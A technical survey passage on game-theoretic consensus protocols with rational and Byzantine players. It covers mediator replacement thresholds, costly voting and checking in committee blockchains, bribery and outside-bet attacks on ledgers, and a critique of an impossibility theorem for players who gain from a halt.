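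The simplest threat is that a player stops cooperating. Suppose ten players each hold one share of a secret, and all ten shares are needed to reveal it. Every player wants to learn the secret and would prefer to be the only one who does. If they simply exchange shares, player 10 can withhold their share, collect the other nine and learn the secret alone.

Abraham and colleagues prevent this with decoy rounds. In each round a trusted mediator gives the players fresh shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and a worthless value otherwise. The players find out which only after they have pooled their shares. If a share is missing, everyone else stops for good. Let a player earn 1 if everyone learns the secret, 4 if it alone does and 0 if nobody does. Silence then earns 4 with probability α and 0 otherwise, or 4α on average. Sending the share is at least as good as long as 4α ≤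 1. With α = 1/4, the players need four rounds on average, and even a coalition of nine can't gain by withholding shares. In general, for every player, α must be no larger than

(payoff if all learn − payoff if none learn) / (best possible payoff − payoff if none learn).

The threat of stopping works because the network is synchronous, so everyone notices a missing share by the end of the round. To choose α, the designer must also know how much a player could gain by learning the secret alone. Stopping must also hurt the player who caused it, so the threat does not deter a player who profits from a halt.

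The players also must not know which round is the last. If they all knew that the exchange would end after round 20, a player could safely stay silent in that round, because the others would have nothing left to withhold. Abraham and colleagues used this idea to prove that when 2k + 3t < n ≤ 3k + 3t, some games have no robust protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds, even though they have one with a finite average number. Their theorem showed that a protocol published by the economist Ben-Porath in 2003 could not be correct, because it used a fixed number of rounds.

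### Replacing a trusted mediator

A trusted mediator would make consensus easy. Everyone would send it a value, and it would send back the majority value. In the secret-sharing scheme, the players can replace the mediator with a joint computation. Economists and cryptographers have asked when players can do this in general while still reaching the same outcomes and keeping the protocol (k,t)-robust. The question covers much more than consensus, including games in which players have to keep their inputs private.

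The thresholds below come from the 2007 paper for synchronous networks and the 2018 paper for asynchronous ones. "Small error" means the result only approximates the mediator's, and players may gain slightly by departing from the protocol, up to a limit the designer can make as small as desired. The last column applies each threshold to ten players, one of whom is Byzantine.

| Network | Sufficient condition | Assumptions | Largest k for n = 10, t = 1 |
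|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3k + 3t | No punishment, payoffs may be unknown | 2 |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment, known payoffs | 3 |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast channel, small error | 3 |
| Synchronous | n > k + 3t | Cryptography, small error | 6 |
| Synchronous | n > k + t | Cryptography, public keys known in advance, small error | 8 |
| Asynchronous | n > 4k + 4t | No punishment, payoffs may be unknown | 1 |
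| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 3t | No punishment, small error | 2 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 4t | Punishment after a deadlock, known payoffs | 1 |
| Asynchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment after a deadlock, known payoffs, small error | 3 |

Stronger assumptions make rational players easier to tolerate. Each rational player counts three times in the bound 3k + 3t, twice in 2k + 3t and once in k + 3t, while a Byzantine player counts three times in all of them. The cryptographic results assume that players can't break codes in the time they have, so they always carry a small error.

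Abraham and colleagues proved that the first four synchronous thresholds are the best possible under their assumptions. For the bound 3k + 3t, they built a game in which players gain from Byzantine behavior exactly when it lets them break an agreement. Any exchange of messages that replaced the mediator in this game would solve a weak form of Byzantine agreement with k + t faulty players, which is impossible without signatures when n ≤ 3(k + t). Such a proof shows that the mediator can't be replaced below the threshold in at least one game. It can be replaced in many others, so a consensus protocol with well-chosen payoffs may still work below the thresholds in the table.

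Asynchrony raises the bound for exact results from 3(k + t) to 4(k + t). The scheduler can delay messages from k + t honest players for an arbitrarily long time. The other players can't distinguish them from players who refuse to take part, so they have to finish without them. Up to k + t of those who remain may also be cheating. The protocols still finish with probability 1, which is consistent with the 1985 theorem of Fischer and colleagues because the players toss coins.

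Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that the bound of 4(k + t) is tight. Their proof centers on four players who try to compute the majority of their inputs. The scheduler keeps player 4 from acting, and player 3 cheats so that players 1 and 2 output 1 even though all four inputs are 0. Geffner and Halpern needed a new argument because Ran Canetti's 1996 proof of the related bound in cryptography had a gap, as Canetti agreed.

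Punishing silence is difficult in an asynchronous network because a missing message may still arrive. The 2018 paper by Abraham and colleagues therefore lets each player write a kind of will, which an executor carries out if the game never ends. A player that waits forever for a message then punishes the coalition through its will. Abraham and colleagues find this less reasonable for Byzantine agreement, where they would assign a stuck player a default move. The threat then disappears unless the default move happens to hurt the coalition. Geffner and Halpern leave open whether fewer players than the 3k + 4t threshold requires would suffice.

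### Preferences that remove an impossibility

Even in a synchronous network with signatures, consensus among ten players tolerates at most four Byzantine ones if honest players who all start with the same value must agree on that value. Groce, Katz and colleagues show in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* that this limit disappears if the designer knows the adversary's preferences. In their synchronous model, one adversary controls t players and the rest are honest. The adversary's payoff depends only on whether the honest players agree on A, agree on B or disagree.

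Suppose the adversary likes disagreement best and A least. All ten players announce their values over a channel that delivers the same message to everyone. They decide on the announced value if all ten announcements match, and on A otherwise. They can't disagree, because they all hear the same announcements. If every honest player holds A, the decision is A whatever the adversary does. If they all hold B, the adversary could announce A to prevent a match, but the decision would then be A, its least favourite outcome. The protocol works even if the adversary controls nine of the ten players. The classical impossibility proof relies on a case in which dishonest players pretend to hold A while the honest ones hold B, and this adversary has no reason to do that.

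Groce and colleagues extend the result to every order of the adversary's preferences and drop the special channel, again for any t < n. If the adversary most prefers disagreement, their protocol uses detectable broadcast, which either delivers everyone's value correctly or makes all honest players abort together. If they abort, the honest players decide on the value the adversary likes least.

The designer has to know which value that is, because the protocol uses it as the threat. A designer who knows only that the adversary likes disagreement best can tolerate just three dishonest players among ten, the classical limit without signatures. Consensus is possible with up to four if the designer instead knows only that the adversary likes disagreement least. Spreading one sender's value is easier in this case and works with up to nine dishonest players. The sender sends its value to everyone,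 and a dishonest sender does not want to cause disagreement by sending different values.

We can know what an adversary wants from a whole protocol without knowing what it wants from each part. The usual way to build consensus out of broadcasts is to have everyone broadcast a value and take the majority. Groce and colleagues found that this construction can fail against a rational adversary, even if each broadcast is secure on its own. The adversary might gain nothing from breaking a single broadcast in isolation, but doing so within the consensus protocol might change the majority to a value it prefers.

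The model also leaves out the possibility that nobody decides. Because the network is synchronous, players in the example treat a missing announcement as a mismatch and decide on A, so an adversary can't halt the protocol by staying silent.

*Rational Broadcast Protocols against Timid Adversaries*, by Yamashita and Yasunaga, assumes an adversary that wants to break a broadcast but doesn't want to get caught. Its payoff rises if an honest player outputs a wrong value although the sender is honest, if two honest players output different values, or if nobody detects its cheating. Dolev and Strong had shown that any deterministic broadcast protocol needs at least t + 1 rounds in the worst case, which their own protocol achieves. Yamashita and Yasunaga's protocol takes only five rounds for any t < n if the adversary behaves harmlessly, which is its best strategy under these preferences. Against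 an adversary that doesn't mind detection, the protocol takes at most t + 5 rounds.

The protocol starts like Dolev and Strong's: the sender signs and sends a value in round 1, and the other players add their signatures in round 2. A player that collects t + 1 of these added signatures for one value knows that an honest player has sent it to everyone. The players then exchange these collections and repeat the reasoning twice, so that by round 5 each knows that the others have the evidence too. If this fails, they continue with Dolev and Strong's slower method. If that also fails, they output no value and declare the sender a cheat.

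Players can exploit this last step by staying silent. Suppose the sender is honest but five of the ten players say nothing, so t = 5. The other players need six signatures but can collect only five. They end up with no value and accuse the honest sender, while nobody detects the five silent players. Yamashita and Yasunaga don't count this as a successful attack, partly because the players could run the protocol again. In their model the adversary earns the same as it would have by behaving well, so the protocol remains an equilibrium. The designer must therefore know that the adversary gains nothing from a halt, because even a slight gain would make silence its best strategy.

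## Why a rational player would withhold messages

A player that wants a decision may still stay silent, because voting uses resources and the others may reach a decision without its vote. Another player may stay silent because it profits when the protocol stops. A small payment for each vote can persuade the first player to vote. The second will vote only if the payment exceeds what it would earn from the halt, and the designers may be unable to find out that amount.

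### When votes cost something

Suppose ten rational players on a synchronous network each choose once whether to vote. Sending a vote lowers a player's payoff by 1. If at least 7 players vote, a decision is reached, which raises every player's payoff by 5, including those who did not vote.

If nobody votes, everyone gets 0, although each player would get 4 if all ten voted. Nobody voting is still an equilibrium, as it was without costs, because a player that votes alone loses 1 and gains nothing.

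Voting by all ten players is not an equilibrium, because any one of them can drop out, keep the benefit of the decision and save 1. The same is true with nine or eight voters. With exactly seven, nobody gains by changing. Each voter gets 4 and would get 0 by dropping out, because there would be no decision. The other three get 5 each, and voting would only cost them 1. *Rational Behaviors in Committee-Based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any quorum q larger than one, the only equilibria without randomness are those in which nobody votes or exactly q players do.

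There are 120 ways to choose seven voters from ten, and everyone would rather be one of the three who don't vote. If the players can't settle who votes, each may vote at random. In one equilibrium of this example, each player votes with a probability of about 78%, and they reach the quorum about 84% of the time. In another, each votes with a probability of about 54%, and they reach it only about 24% of the time.

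Even if the players settle who votes, seven voters leave no margin for faults. With a quorum of 7, ten players can normally lose three votes to crashes or sabotage and still reach a decision. Here the free-riders are already withholding three votes, so one crash among the other seven players prevents a decision.

Now suppose the protocol pays 5 to each player that voted for the decision and nothing to the others. The eighth, ninth and tenth voters then each gain 4 by voting, so the two equilibria are that everyone votes or nobody does. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues call voting by everyone inefficient, because it costs 10 in total when seven votes, at a cost of 7, would be enough. But the three extra votes also allow the protocol to survive crashes.

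Under this reward, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to vote, because a lone voter pays 1 and earns nothing. To remove this equilibrium, the protocol has to pay for votes even when they don't lead to a decision. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2021) point out in *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries* that the protocol can reimburse the cost of voting because votes are visible to everyone. A payment of exactly 1 makes a lone voter indifferent, and anything above 1 makes voting worthwhile whatever the others do.

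Players may hold back even when sending messages doesn't lower their payoff. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021) models a leader that sends a message and other players that forward it, after which each player chooses whether to commit to it. A player that commits is rewarded if all other rational players also commit, and penalized if they don't. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody ever commits, because a player that commits alone receives only the penalty.

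Halaburda and colleagues also found equilibria in which a rational leader withholds its message from some players because it wants consensus. Suppose a fifth of a very large committee is Byzantine, everyone expects a rational leader to send its message to half the players, and all rational recipients forward it. A player then receives between 40% and 50% of the possible copies when the leader is rational, depending on what the Byzantine players forward. If it receives more, it infers that the leader is Byzantine and doesn't commit. A rational leader that sent its message to everyone would therefore prevent consensus. These equilibria exist only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty, and they depend entirely on what players expect of one another.

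### Passing a message to fewer players

A player can also save money by sending a message to fewer recipients than the protocol requires. Clement, Li and colleagues showed in *BAR Primer* that this incentive undermines Dolev and Strong's broadcast protocol, which tolerates any number of Byzantine players in a synchronous network. A rational player skips part of the forwarding.

With ten players and t0 = 3, the protocol runs for four rounds. A player that receives the leader's signed value in round 1 should add its own signature and forward the value to the eight players who have not signed it. A "lazy" player forwards it to only three. The leader and these three recipients make four players, of whom at most three are Byzantine. At least one of the four therefore follows the protocol and sends the value to everyone, so the broadcast still works even though the lazy player sends five fewer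 messages.

In general, a lazy player forwards a value to t0 + 1 − s players, where s is the number of players it knows have already signed the value. A lazy leader starts by sending its value to t0 + 1 players, which is four instead of nine when t0 = 3 and n = 10. In the last round, lazy players send every message the protocol requires, because others would have no time left to forward the value. This strategy saves messages whenever n > t0 + 2 and the leader is not Byzantine, so following the protocol is not an equilibrium.

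The shortcut is harmless only if others don't take it. Suppose an honest but lazy leader sends its value to four players, three of whom are Byzantine and send no messages. The fourth is also lazy and forwards the value to only three players, who may be the same three Byzantine players. If so, the leader and the fourth player accept the value, but the remaining five never receive it and conclude that the leader is faulty, so agreement fails.

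This failure occurs only because messages have a cost. In their earlier paper, Clement and colleagues prove that Dolev and Strong's protocol is (k,t)-robust if messages are free. They also design a replacement protocol in which forwarding properly is an equilibrium no matter how many of the other players are Byzantine, provided that players judge a strategy by its worst case.

The argument gives weaker support to the claim that all players would become lazy. A player gains from the shortcut when the others forward in full, but might not gain if the others are lazy too, because the broadcast may then fail. The proof shows that the protocol is not an equilibrium, but not which behaviour would replace it.

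### Voting without checking

In a ledger, a vote should also mean that the voter has checked the proposed block, for example that it doesn't spend the same coins twice. Checking takes more work than voting, and nobody can see whether a player has done it.

Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2020), in *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains*, modelled this as a game. The members of a committee take turns proposing a block. The others choose whether to check it and whether to vote for it, and if it doesn't reach the quorum, the next member proposes. Each player that voted for an accepted block earns a reward R, and every rational player loses κ if the block is invalid, because the ledger loses credibility. Checking costs c_check and voting costs c_send, with

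κ > R > c_check > c_send.

Byzantine players propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones. The network is synchronous and everyone sees the same votes, so the ledger can't fork. But it can stop accepting blocks, which violates termination, or accept an invalid block, which violates validity, the requirement that every accepted block obey the ledger's rules.

The game has several equilibria. For 10 players and a quorum of 7, the paper's conditions give the first and last rows below, and the slightly wider condition from the 2021 paper gives the middle row.

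| What the rational players do | Number of Byzantine players, t | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks or votes | 1 to 3 | No block is ever accepted |
| Everyone votes and nobody checks | 1 or 2 | Byzantine proposers get invalid blocks accepted |
| Some check, the others vote unchecked | 1 or 2, if κ and R are large enough | Only valid blocks are accepted, by round t + 1 at the latest |

Universal silence persists for the same reason as in the simpler voting game. In the preprint *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains*, Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2019) consider every alternative open to a lone player: voting blindly, checking without voting, or combining checking with any voting rule. With at most three Byzantine players, each option lowers the player's payoff and none can bring the votes up to seven. Even with only one Byzantine player and nine rational ones,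 the ledger may never accept a block.

The second row shows a different failure. With two Byzantine players and eight rational ones who vote blindly, an invalid block from a Byzantine proposer gets all ten votes. A rational player who checked the block and refused to vote would reduce the count to nine, which still exceeds the quorum. That player would pay for the check and lose its reward without changing the result.

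Telling everyone to check doesn't solve this because, as with lazy forwarding, each player can safely neglect the duty as long as the others perform it. If all eight rational players checked, an invalid block would get only the two Byzantine votes. One player could then vote without checking, because a third vote would still leave the block far short of the quorum. The 2021 paper by Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues proves that universal checking is not an equilibrium whenever q > t + 1.

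The good equilibrium in the last row works because it leaves so few checkers that one of them voting blindly can get an invalid block accepted. With t = 2, players 1 to 6 are supposed to check and players 7 to 10 vote blindly. An invalid block can get the four blind votes and two Byzantine ones. If one of the checkers also votes blindly, its vote may be the seventh, which gets the block accepted, and the checker then loses κ. The paper's formula for this case requires κ > 16c_check − 2c_send, so if a check costs 2 and a vote costs 1, accepting an invalid block must cost each player more than 30. The reward must also be at least 3.5.

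This arrangement requires every player to know its place in the order and how many Byzantine players to expect. If there were only one Byzantine player, an invalid block would get at most five votes, and a checker could again skip its check without risk. Players also won't necessarily choose a good equilibrium just because one exists. The 2021 paper proposes changing the prescribed protocol to match the good equilibrium, so that players have a reason to expect this behaviour from each other.

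Payments that prevent silence can make blind voting more attractive. In *Rational Behaviors in Committee-Based Blockchains*, Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues consider a committee without Byzantine players in which a proposer produces an invalid block by accident with probability p. If the protocol rewards only those who vote, the equilibria include one in which all ten vote blindly. If it rewards the whole committee and

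κ ≥ R − c_send + c_check/p,

either nobody votes, or one player checks, six vote blindly and three do nothing. Invalid blocks never pass in this case, because the checker's vote is always needed. But the committee again has no spare vote if a machine crashes. If accidents happen once in a hundred rounds, c_check/p is a hundred times the cost of a check, so rare errors require a very large κ to keep even one player checking.

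Designers can also penalize members who vote without checking a block. *Committee-Based Blockchains as Games between Opportunistic Players and Adversaries* (2024) studies a version of the committee game in which members who vote for an invalid block lose some of their deposit. Invalid blocks still pass in equilibrium if this penalty is limited. A player can avoid the penalty by not voting, so it makes silence more attractive to a player that doesn't want to check the block.

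### Profiting from silence

A protocol can offer rewards that cover the costs of voting and checking. *CoBRA* (2025), which proposes rules for confirming transactions on proof-of-stake blockchains, assumes that the rewards do so. It also assumes that a rational validator censors transactions or double-spends only for a bribe larger than its potential loss from slashing. Under that assumption, a small bribe is enough to make a validator withhold its vote, because slashing usually applies to double voting and not to a missing vote.

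In the voting game that pays 5 to each voter, a player that votes for a successful decision earns 4 after costs. Four silent players can prevent the decision, so an outsider can halt the protocol by paying four players slightly more than 4 each, or about 16 per decision. Causing a fork also takes four players at q = 7, but each would have to risk its deposit, which may be worth thousands of such rewards. A player that expects four others to stay silent will accept almost any bribe to do the same, because its own vote would earn nothing.

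Validators can also take bribes to leave out particular transactions. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) describes timelock bribing, in which such a bribe lets someone take money from a contract with a deadline. For example, a contract might pay Alice if she submits a secret code by Friday and return the money to Bob otherwise. Bob can offer the validators part of the money to leave out Alice's transaction until Saturday. The ledger continues to accept other transactions, so this is censorship rather than a halt. The size of the bribe depends on how much Bob could gain from the contract, and the designers of the consensus protocol don't control that amount.

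A coalition could also use silence for extortion. With q = 7, four players can stop a payment system and demand money to restart it. The four lose their voting rewards while it is down, but the users may lose much more and be willing to pay. An extortionist wants the system to restart eventually, because that is what it gets paid for, but a player that has bet against the system may prefer that it never does. Srivastava and Gujar prove an impossibility result for players who prefer no progress to any decision.

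### Betting against the ledger

Ford and Böhme (2019) argue in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* that in any system that anyone can join, a participant with a large deposit may still have reason to attack the ledger. The attack would make the deposit worth less, but the attacker can make more money outside the system than they lose inside it.

The argument has three premises. First, participants can join without revealing who they are, which makes it hard for the police to find an attacker. Second, the system is not the dominant part of the world economy, so an outsider can raise or borrow as much money as the system is worth. Third, the system's security depends on participants behaving rationally, so some loss-making behaviour could break it. Otherwise, the system would already be secure against Byzantine players.

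Suppose a ledger has ten voting seats, each requiring a deposit of $1 million in the ledger's own coins. An attacker buys four seats. On an outside exchange, it borrows tokens that track the coin's price and sells them for $30 million. It then stops sending messages from its four seats, and the ledger halts. If the price falls by 20%, the attacker can buy the tokens back for $24 million, return them and keep $6 million. Its deposits lose $0.8 million in value, leaving a net gain of $5.2 million before lost voting rewards and trading costs. Someone looking only at the ledger would see the attacker losing money, because the profit comes from a trade made elsewhere.

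Ford and Böhme count both denial of service and incorrect results as failures. The attack doesn't have to succeed every time, because the attacker knows that a failure is more likely than other traders believe and can therefore place bets that are profitable on average. Ford and Böhme compare the attacker to investors who profited from credit default swaps in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

Ford and Böhme call their argument a "rough and informal sketch", and some of its steps depend on the market. Enough traders must be willing to take the other side of the bet, and the attacker must build its position without alarming them. The price must also fall far enough for the profit from the bet to cover the cost of the seats and the loan. Ford and Böhme expect outside bets to become easier as a system grows, because larger systems attract larger markets for betting on them.

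For open systems, Ford and Böhme recommend treating any player who might profit in this way as Byzantine. The protocol can then tolerate far fewer such players. Under partial synchrony, at most three of ten players can be Byzantine, so if one is malicious for other reasons, only two may have outside bets. If all ten might take a bribe, all ten count as Byzantine, and no protocol can tolerate that many. Aiyer and colleagues separated rational players from Byzantine ones because of this difficulty.

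When checking whether a protocol stays within its fault limit, a designer can count only the rational players who could plausibly act together, instead of all of them. In a group of ten, one Byzantine player and a coalition of two would then be within the limit, even if the other seven were also rational. The designer must estimate how large a coalition can become, and a public offer of bribes might recruit players who have never communicated with each other.

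Treating profiteers as Byzantine doesn't fully answer Ford and Böhme's argument either. It assumes that at most three players are Byzantine, which is also an assumption about behaviour, and the attacker in the example violates it by buying a fourth seat. Byzantine fault tolerance with q = 7 doesn't protect against that purchase. It does ensure that the attacker must control at least four seats, whereas a protocol that relies on rational behaviour might fail with fewer. The protection therefore depends on how hard those seats are to acquire.

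Ford and Böhme accept that closed systems may be different. If the participants are identified companies bound by contracts, the threat of a lawsuit can outweigh the profit from an outside bet. But a company sued for withholding votes can claim that its machines had crashed, and the other participants would have to prove otherwise.

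## The impossibility result for players who gain from a halt

An attacker who has bet against a ledger wants it to stop, and the easiest way to stop it is to stay silent. Srivastava and Gujar model such players and conclude that no protocol can guarantee consensus under partial synchrony if Byzantine players and rational players who gain from a halt together make up at least a third of the group. They also prove a companion result for players who gain from censorship. In both proofs, they assume that a coalition of this size can always deny the others a quorum by staying silent, which is true only for some quorums.

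### Four types of rational player

In the model, players take turns as leader. In each round the leader proposes a block and the others vote on it. The ledger can be in one of four states: no progress, censorship, fork or honest execution. Srivastava and Gujar sort rational players by the states they gain from. They set every gain to a positive constant α and every loss to −α.

| Type | No progress | Censorship | Fork | Honest execution |
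|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α | α | α | 0 |
| 2 | −α | α | α | 0 |
| 1 | −α | −α | α | 0 |
| 0 | −α | −α | −α | 0 |

The trader with an outside bet is a type 3 player, because anything that damages the ledger lowers the price. A player bribed to block someone's payment is closer to type 2, since it still earns money from a running ledger. A type 1 player gains only from forks, for example by spending coins twice. A type 0 player wants the ledger to work but may still skip voting or checking to save effort, as in the committee games of Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues.

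The table has no row for a player who gains from a halt but loses from a fork. An example would be a company that runs a competing payment service and wants an outage, but doesn't want the ledger's records corrupted because it holds many of the ledger's coins.

When a group contains several types, Srivastava and Gujar treat every member as having the highest type. One type 3 player and three type 0 players then count as four type 3 players, although only one of the four wants a halt. Their results are therefore too pessimistic unless k counts only the players who gain from the failure in question.

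A rational player can follow the protocol, stay silent or double vote. Its payoff in round r is

uᵢ(r) = E[f(σ, θ)] − L · D,

where f(σ, θ) is the table's entry for state σ and type θ, and E is the average over the states that may result. L is the player's deposit. D is 1 if there is proof that the player broke the protocol and 0 otherwise. Honest players must never lose their deposits, except with negligible probability. The payoff over all rounds is

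Uᵢ = Σ δʳ uᵢ(r),

where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives later rounds less weight. With δ = 0.9, a permanent halt is worth α + 0.9α + 0.81α + …, or 10α in total.

Srivastava and Gujar also use "robust" differently from Abraham and colleagues. They call a protocol robust if the honest players still agree, keep the same order and make progress when rational players maximize their utility. If the game has several equilibria, they require the protocol to be secure in the worst one.

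### The proof about halts

Theorem 1 states that if the rational players are of type 3, no protocol is robust when

⌈n/3⌉ ≤ k + t ≤ ⌈n/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For ten players both ends of this range are 4, so the theorem concerns a coalition of exactly four. The upper end only reflects the assumption that most players are honest, and a larger coalition would be harder to withstand. In a two-page conference version, Srivastava and Gujar leave out the lower end and state the impossibility for k + t < n/2 and t < n/3. Read literally, this would rule out consensus with a single rational player among ten, although its silence would still leave nine votes.

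The proof runs as follows:

1. Any quorum that is safe against t0 ≥ 1 Byzantine players is larger than n/2.
2. The protocol therefore can't decide without a vote from at least one member of the coalition.
3. If the whole coalition stays silent, no decision is reached. Under partial synchrony, silence looks like delay, so D = 0 and nobody loses a deposit.
4. Each rational member gets α from the halt and would get 0 from honest execution, so it prefers silence.

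Srivastava and Gujar give the total payoff from permanent silence as α, but their own formula gives α/(1 − δ). The slip is harmless because both values are positive.

In this model, silence goes unpunished because the condition on penalties rules out a fine for every missing vote, which would sometimes hit an honest player whose vote was late. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of design choices in the Tendermint consensus protocol, the method for blaming validators for a stall needs a stronger network model than partial synchrony. A July 2025 IIIT Hyderabad summary of Srivastava's master's thesis describes accountability and penalties as crucial for security against rational players, but neither is available here against a player who merely sends nothing.

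The mistake is inferring that a quorum above n/2 needs a vote from the coalition. In the theorem's range, the n − k − t honest players outside the coalition are more than half of the group. For example, if six of ten players are honest, they can reach a quorum of six without the coalition. The inference would be valid if at most half of the players were honest, but the theorem excludes that case.

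### When silence is enough

With ten players, t0 = 3 and q = 7, four silent players leave only six votes, so the ledger halts. With t0 = 1, the designers may choose q = 6, and the same four players can't stop the remaining six from deciding. With t0 = 2, the smallest safe quorum is 7, so four silent players again halt the ledger.

The argument can still fail when the design bound is high. For twelve players, the theorem covers coalitions of four and five, and t0 can be at most 3. The designers may then choose q = 8. If four players stay silent, the remaining eight votes are enough, but if five do, only seven remain.

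The general condition follows from the two quorum limits. To survive the coalition's silence, the protocol needs q ≤ n − k − t. To survive t0 double voters, it needs 2q − n > t0. A quorum can meet both conditions only if

n > t0 + 2(k + t).

If this inequality fails, players can halt the protocol by withholding messages, whichever permitted quorum it uses. When it holds, the designers can choose a quorum that the honest players can reach alone. The table compares the coalitions the theorem covers with those that can actually halt a protocol with the smallest safe quorum.

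| Players n | Design bound t0 | Smallest safe q | Coalition sizes in Theorem 1 | Sizes in that range that can halt by silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 | none |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 to 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56 | 34 to 49 | 45 to 49 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 to 49 | 34 to 49 |

If n is a multiple of three, the silence argument always fails for a coalition of exactly n/3 players, because it requires t0 ≥ n/3 and no quorum protocol can be built for that many Byzantine players. With a hundred players and a low design bound, the argument fails for most of the range.

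The lower quorum makes forks easier. At q = 6, two double voters among ten players are enough for a fork. If t0 = 1 and at most one player is actually Byzantine, a coalition of four contains at least three rational players. One of them can join the Byzantine player in double voting, and type 3 players gain from a fork just as they do from a halt. Whether the protocol avoids the impossibility result in Theorem 1 therefore depends on whether the deposits deter double voting.

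The deposit needed depends on how long the fork pays and on how the coalition shares its gains. A player acting for itself won't double vote if its deposit L exceeds α when the fork pays for one round, or 10α when it pays forever and δ = 0.9. But all three rational players gain from the fork, and only the one that double voted loses its deposit. If the other two can compensate it, the deposit must exceed the combined gain of all three, which is 3α for one round and 30α if the fork pays forever. No deposit is large enough to satisfy the strict version of resilience that Abraham and colleagues proposed in 2006, because the other two players gain however much the double voter loses.

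The deposit must also remain until the honest players discover the double vote. In the impossibility proof of *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), a group of players cut off from the rest may confirm transactions that transfer stake to others. By the time the network reconnects, the double voter may have no stake left to confiscate.

### Counting silent rational players as crashed

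Suppose the deposits do deter double voting. A rational player who wants a halt can then do nothing worse than withhold messages, and for the vote count it is the same as a crashed player. Putting k in place of c in the bound for mixed faults gives

n > 3t + 2k.

If the deposits don't deter double voting, the rational player can do everything that a Byzantine player can, and the limit is

n > 3(t + k).

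These two limits, which Srivastava and Gujar do not state, follow from combining their player types with the older vote counts, assuming that the designers set t0 equal to the actual number of Byzantine players.

Applied to the only coalition size that Theorem 1 covers for ten players, the first limit gives the following results.

| Byzantine players t | Rational players k | 3t + 2k | Workable quorum if deposits deter double voting |
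|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | none |

The theorem's conclusion is correct only for the two lower rows. A coalition of four is harder to withstand when more of its members are Byzantine, because each Byzantine member can double-vote as well as stay silent. Srivastava and Gujar's range depends only on the sum k + t, so it does not reflect this difference.

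If the deposits don't deter double voting, none of the rows has a workable quorum, since 3(t + k) = 12 in all of them. The theorem's lower end, ⌈n/3⌉, is then exactly right. But the coalition would break the protocol with q = 6 by forking it, whereas the proof relies on the coalition withholding messages. The result also adds little to the classical limit here, because it amounts to counting anyone who might profit from a failure as Byzantine, as Ford and Böhme recommend for open systems.

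The missing type of player gains from a halt but loses from a fork, and so has no reason to double vote. The limit n > 3t + 2k therefore applies for this type even without deposits.

Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, use a more general form of both limits. They write t^L for the number of misbehaving players with which a protocol stays live and t^S for the number with which it stays safe. No protocol under partial synchrony can do better than

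2t^L + t^S < n,

and the matching quorums satisfy (n + t^S)/2 < q ≤ n − t^L. Setting t^L = t + k and t^S = t gives n > 3t + 2k. Setting both equal to t + k gives n > 3(t + k).

Neu and colleagues want to let each user of a ledger choose between more safety and more liveness, but they consider only choices with t^S ≥ t^L because a ledger that keeps growing while its users disagree is of questionable use. This objection is convincing if the same players may either stay silent or double vote. But if k of the players will only ever stay silent, the ledger can keep growing with t + k silent players and remain consistent, because at most t players double vote. The UpRight library covers this case with separate settings for missing and wrong messages.

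A protocol without a fixed quorum doesn't escape either limit, because the three-run argument still applies with silent rational players in place of crashed ones. The designers don't know which players are rational, so they must allow for a coalition that holds exactly the seats the argument requires. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* contains the same kind of argument with groups measured by their share of the stake, so giving more votes to players with larger deposits doesn't help either.

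A missing vote has the same effect on the count whatever the reason for it, although the reason affects what might persuade the voter to vote. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers validators who follow the protocol but must judge the meaning of what they sign. Some of them may wrongly reject a valid proposal, abstain or run out of time. If up to u of their votes are unusable, the proof of liveness requires q ≤ n − t − u, the same condition as for k silent rational players, with u in place of k. With ten players, one of them Byzantine, a quorum of 6 tolerates either three such mistakes or three silent players who have bet against the ledger.

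### One silent player and four

Srivastava and Gujar compare a player's payoff when the whole coalition is silent with its payoff when everyone follows the protocol. This shows that the coalition gains as a group, but not that a member gains by falling silent while the others vote. The payoffs in one round for a type 3 player in a group of ten with q = 7 are as follows.

| Other players who stay silent | Payoff from voting | Payoff from silence |
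|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | α |
| 4 or more | α | α |

If all nine others vote, the player's silence changes nothing. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for everyone to vote, even if all ten players would prefer the ledger to halt, and no coalition of up to three players can gain by deviating. Srivastava and Gujar assume that a rational player follows the protocol unless it gains more than a negligible amount by deviating, so a player votes in the tied cases in the top row.

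This equilibrium is weak, however, because silence never gives a player a lower payoff than voting, and gives a higher one when exactly three others are silent. A player who suspects that the others may stay silent therefore has a reason to do the same. Silence by exactly four players is also an equilibrium. If one of the four voted instead, it would complete the quorum and its payoff would drop from α to 0.

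If three Byzantine players stay silent, all seven other votes are needed, so a single type 3 player can halt the ledger without coordinating with anyone. If there are no Byzantine players, four rational players must withhold their votes together to halt it. Theorem 1 treats both cases alike because the model allows any collusion among rational and Byzantine players. For a designer who doubts that rational players can coordinate, the case with silent Byzantine players is the main concern.

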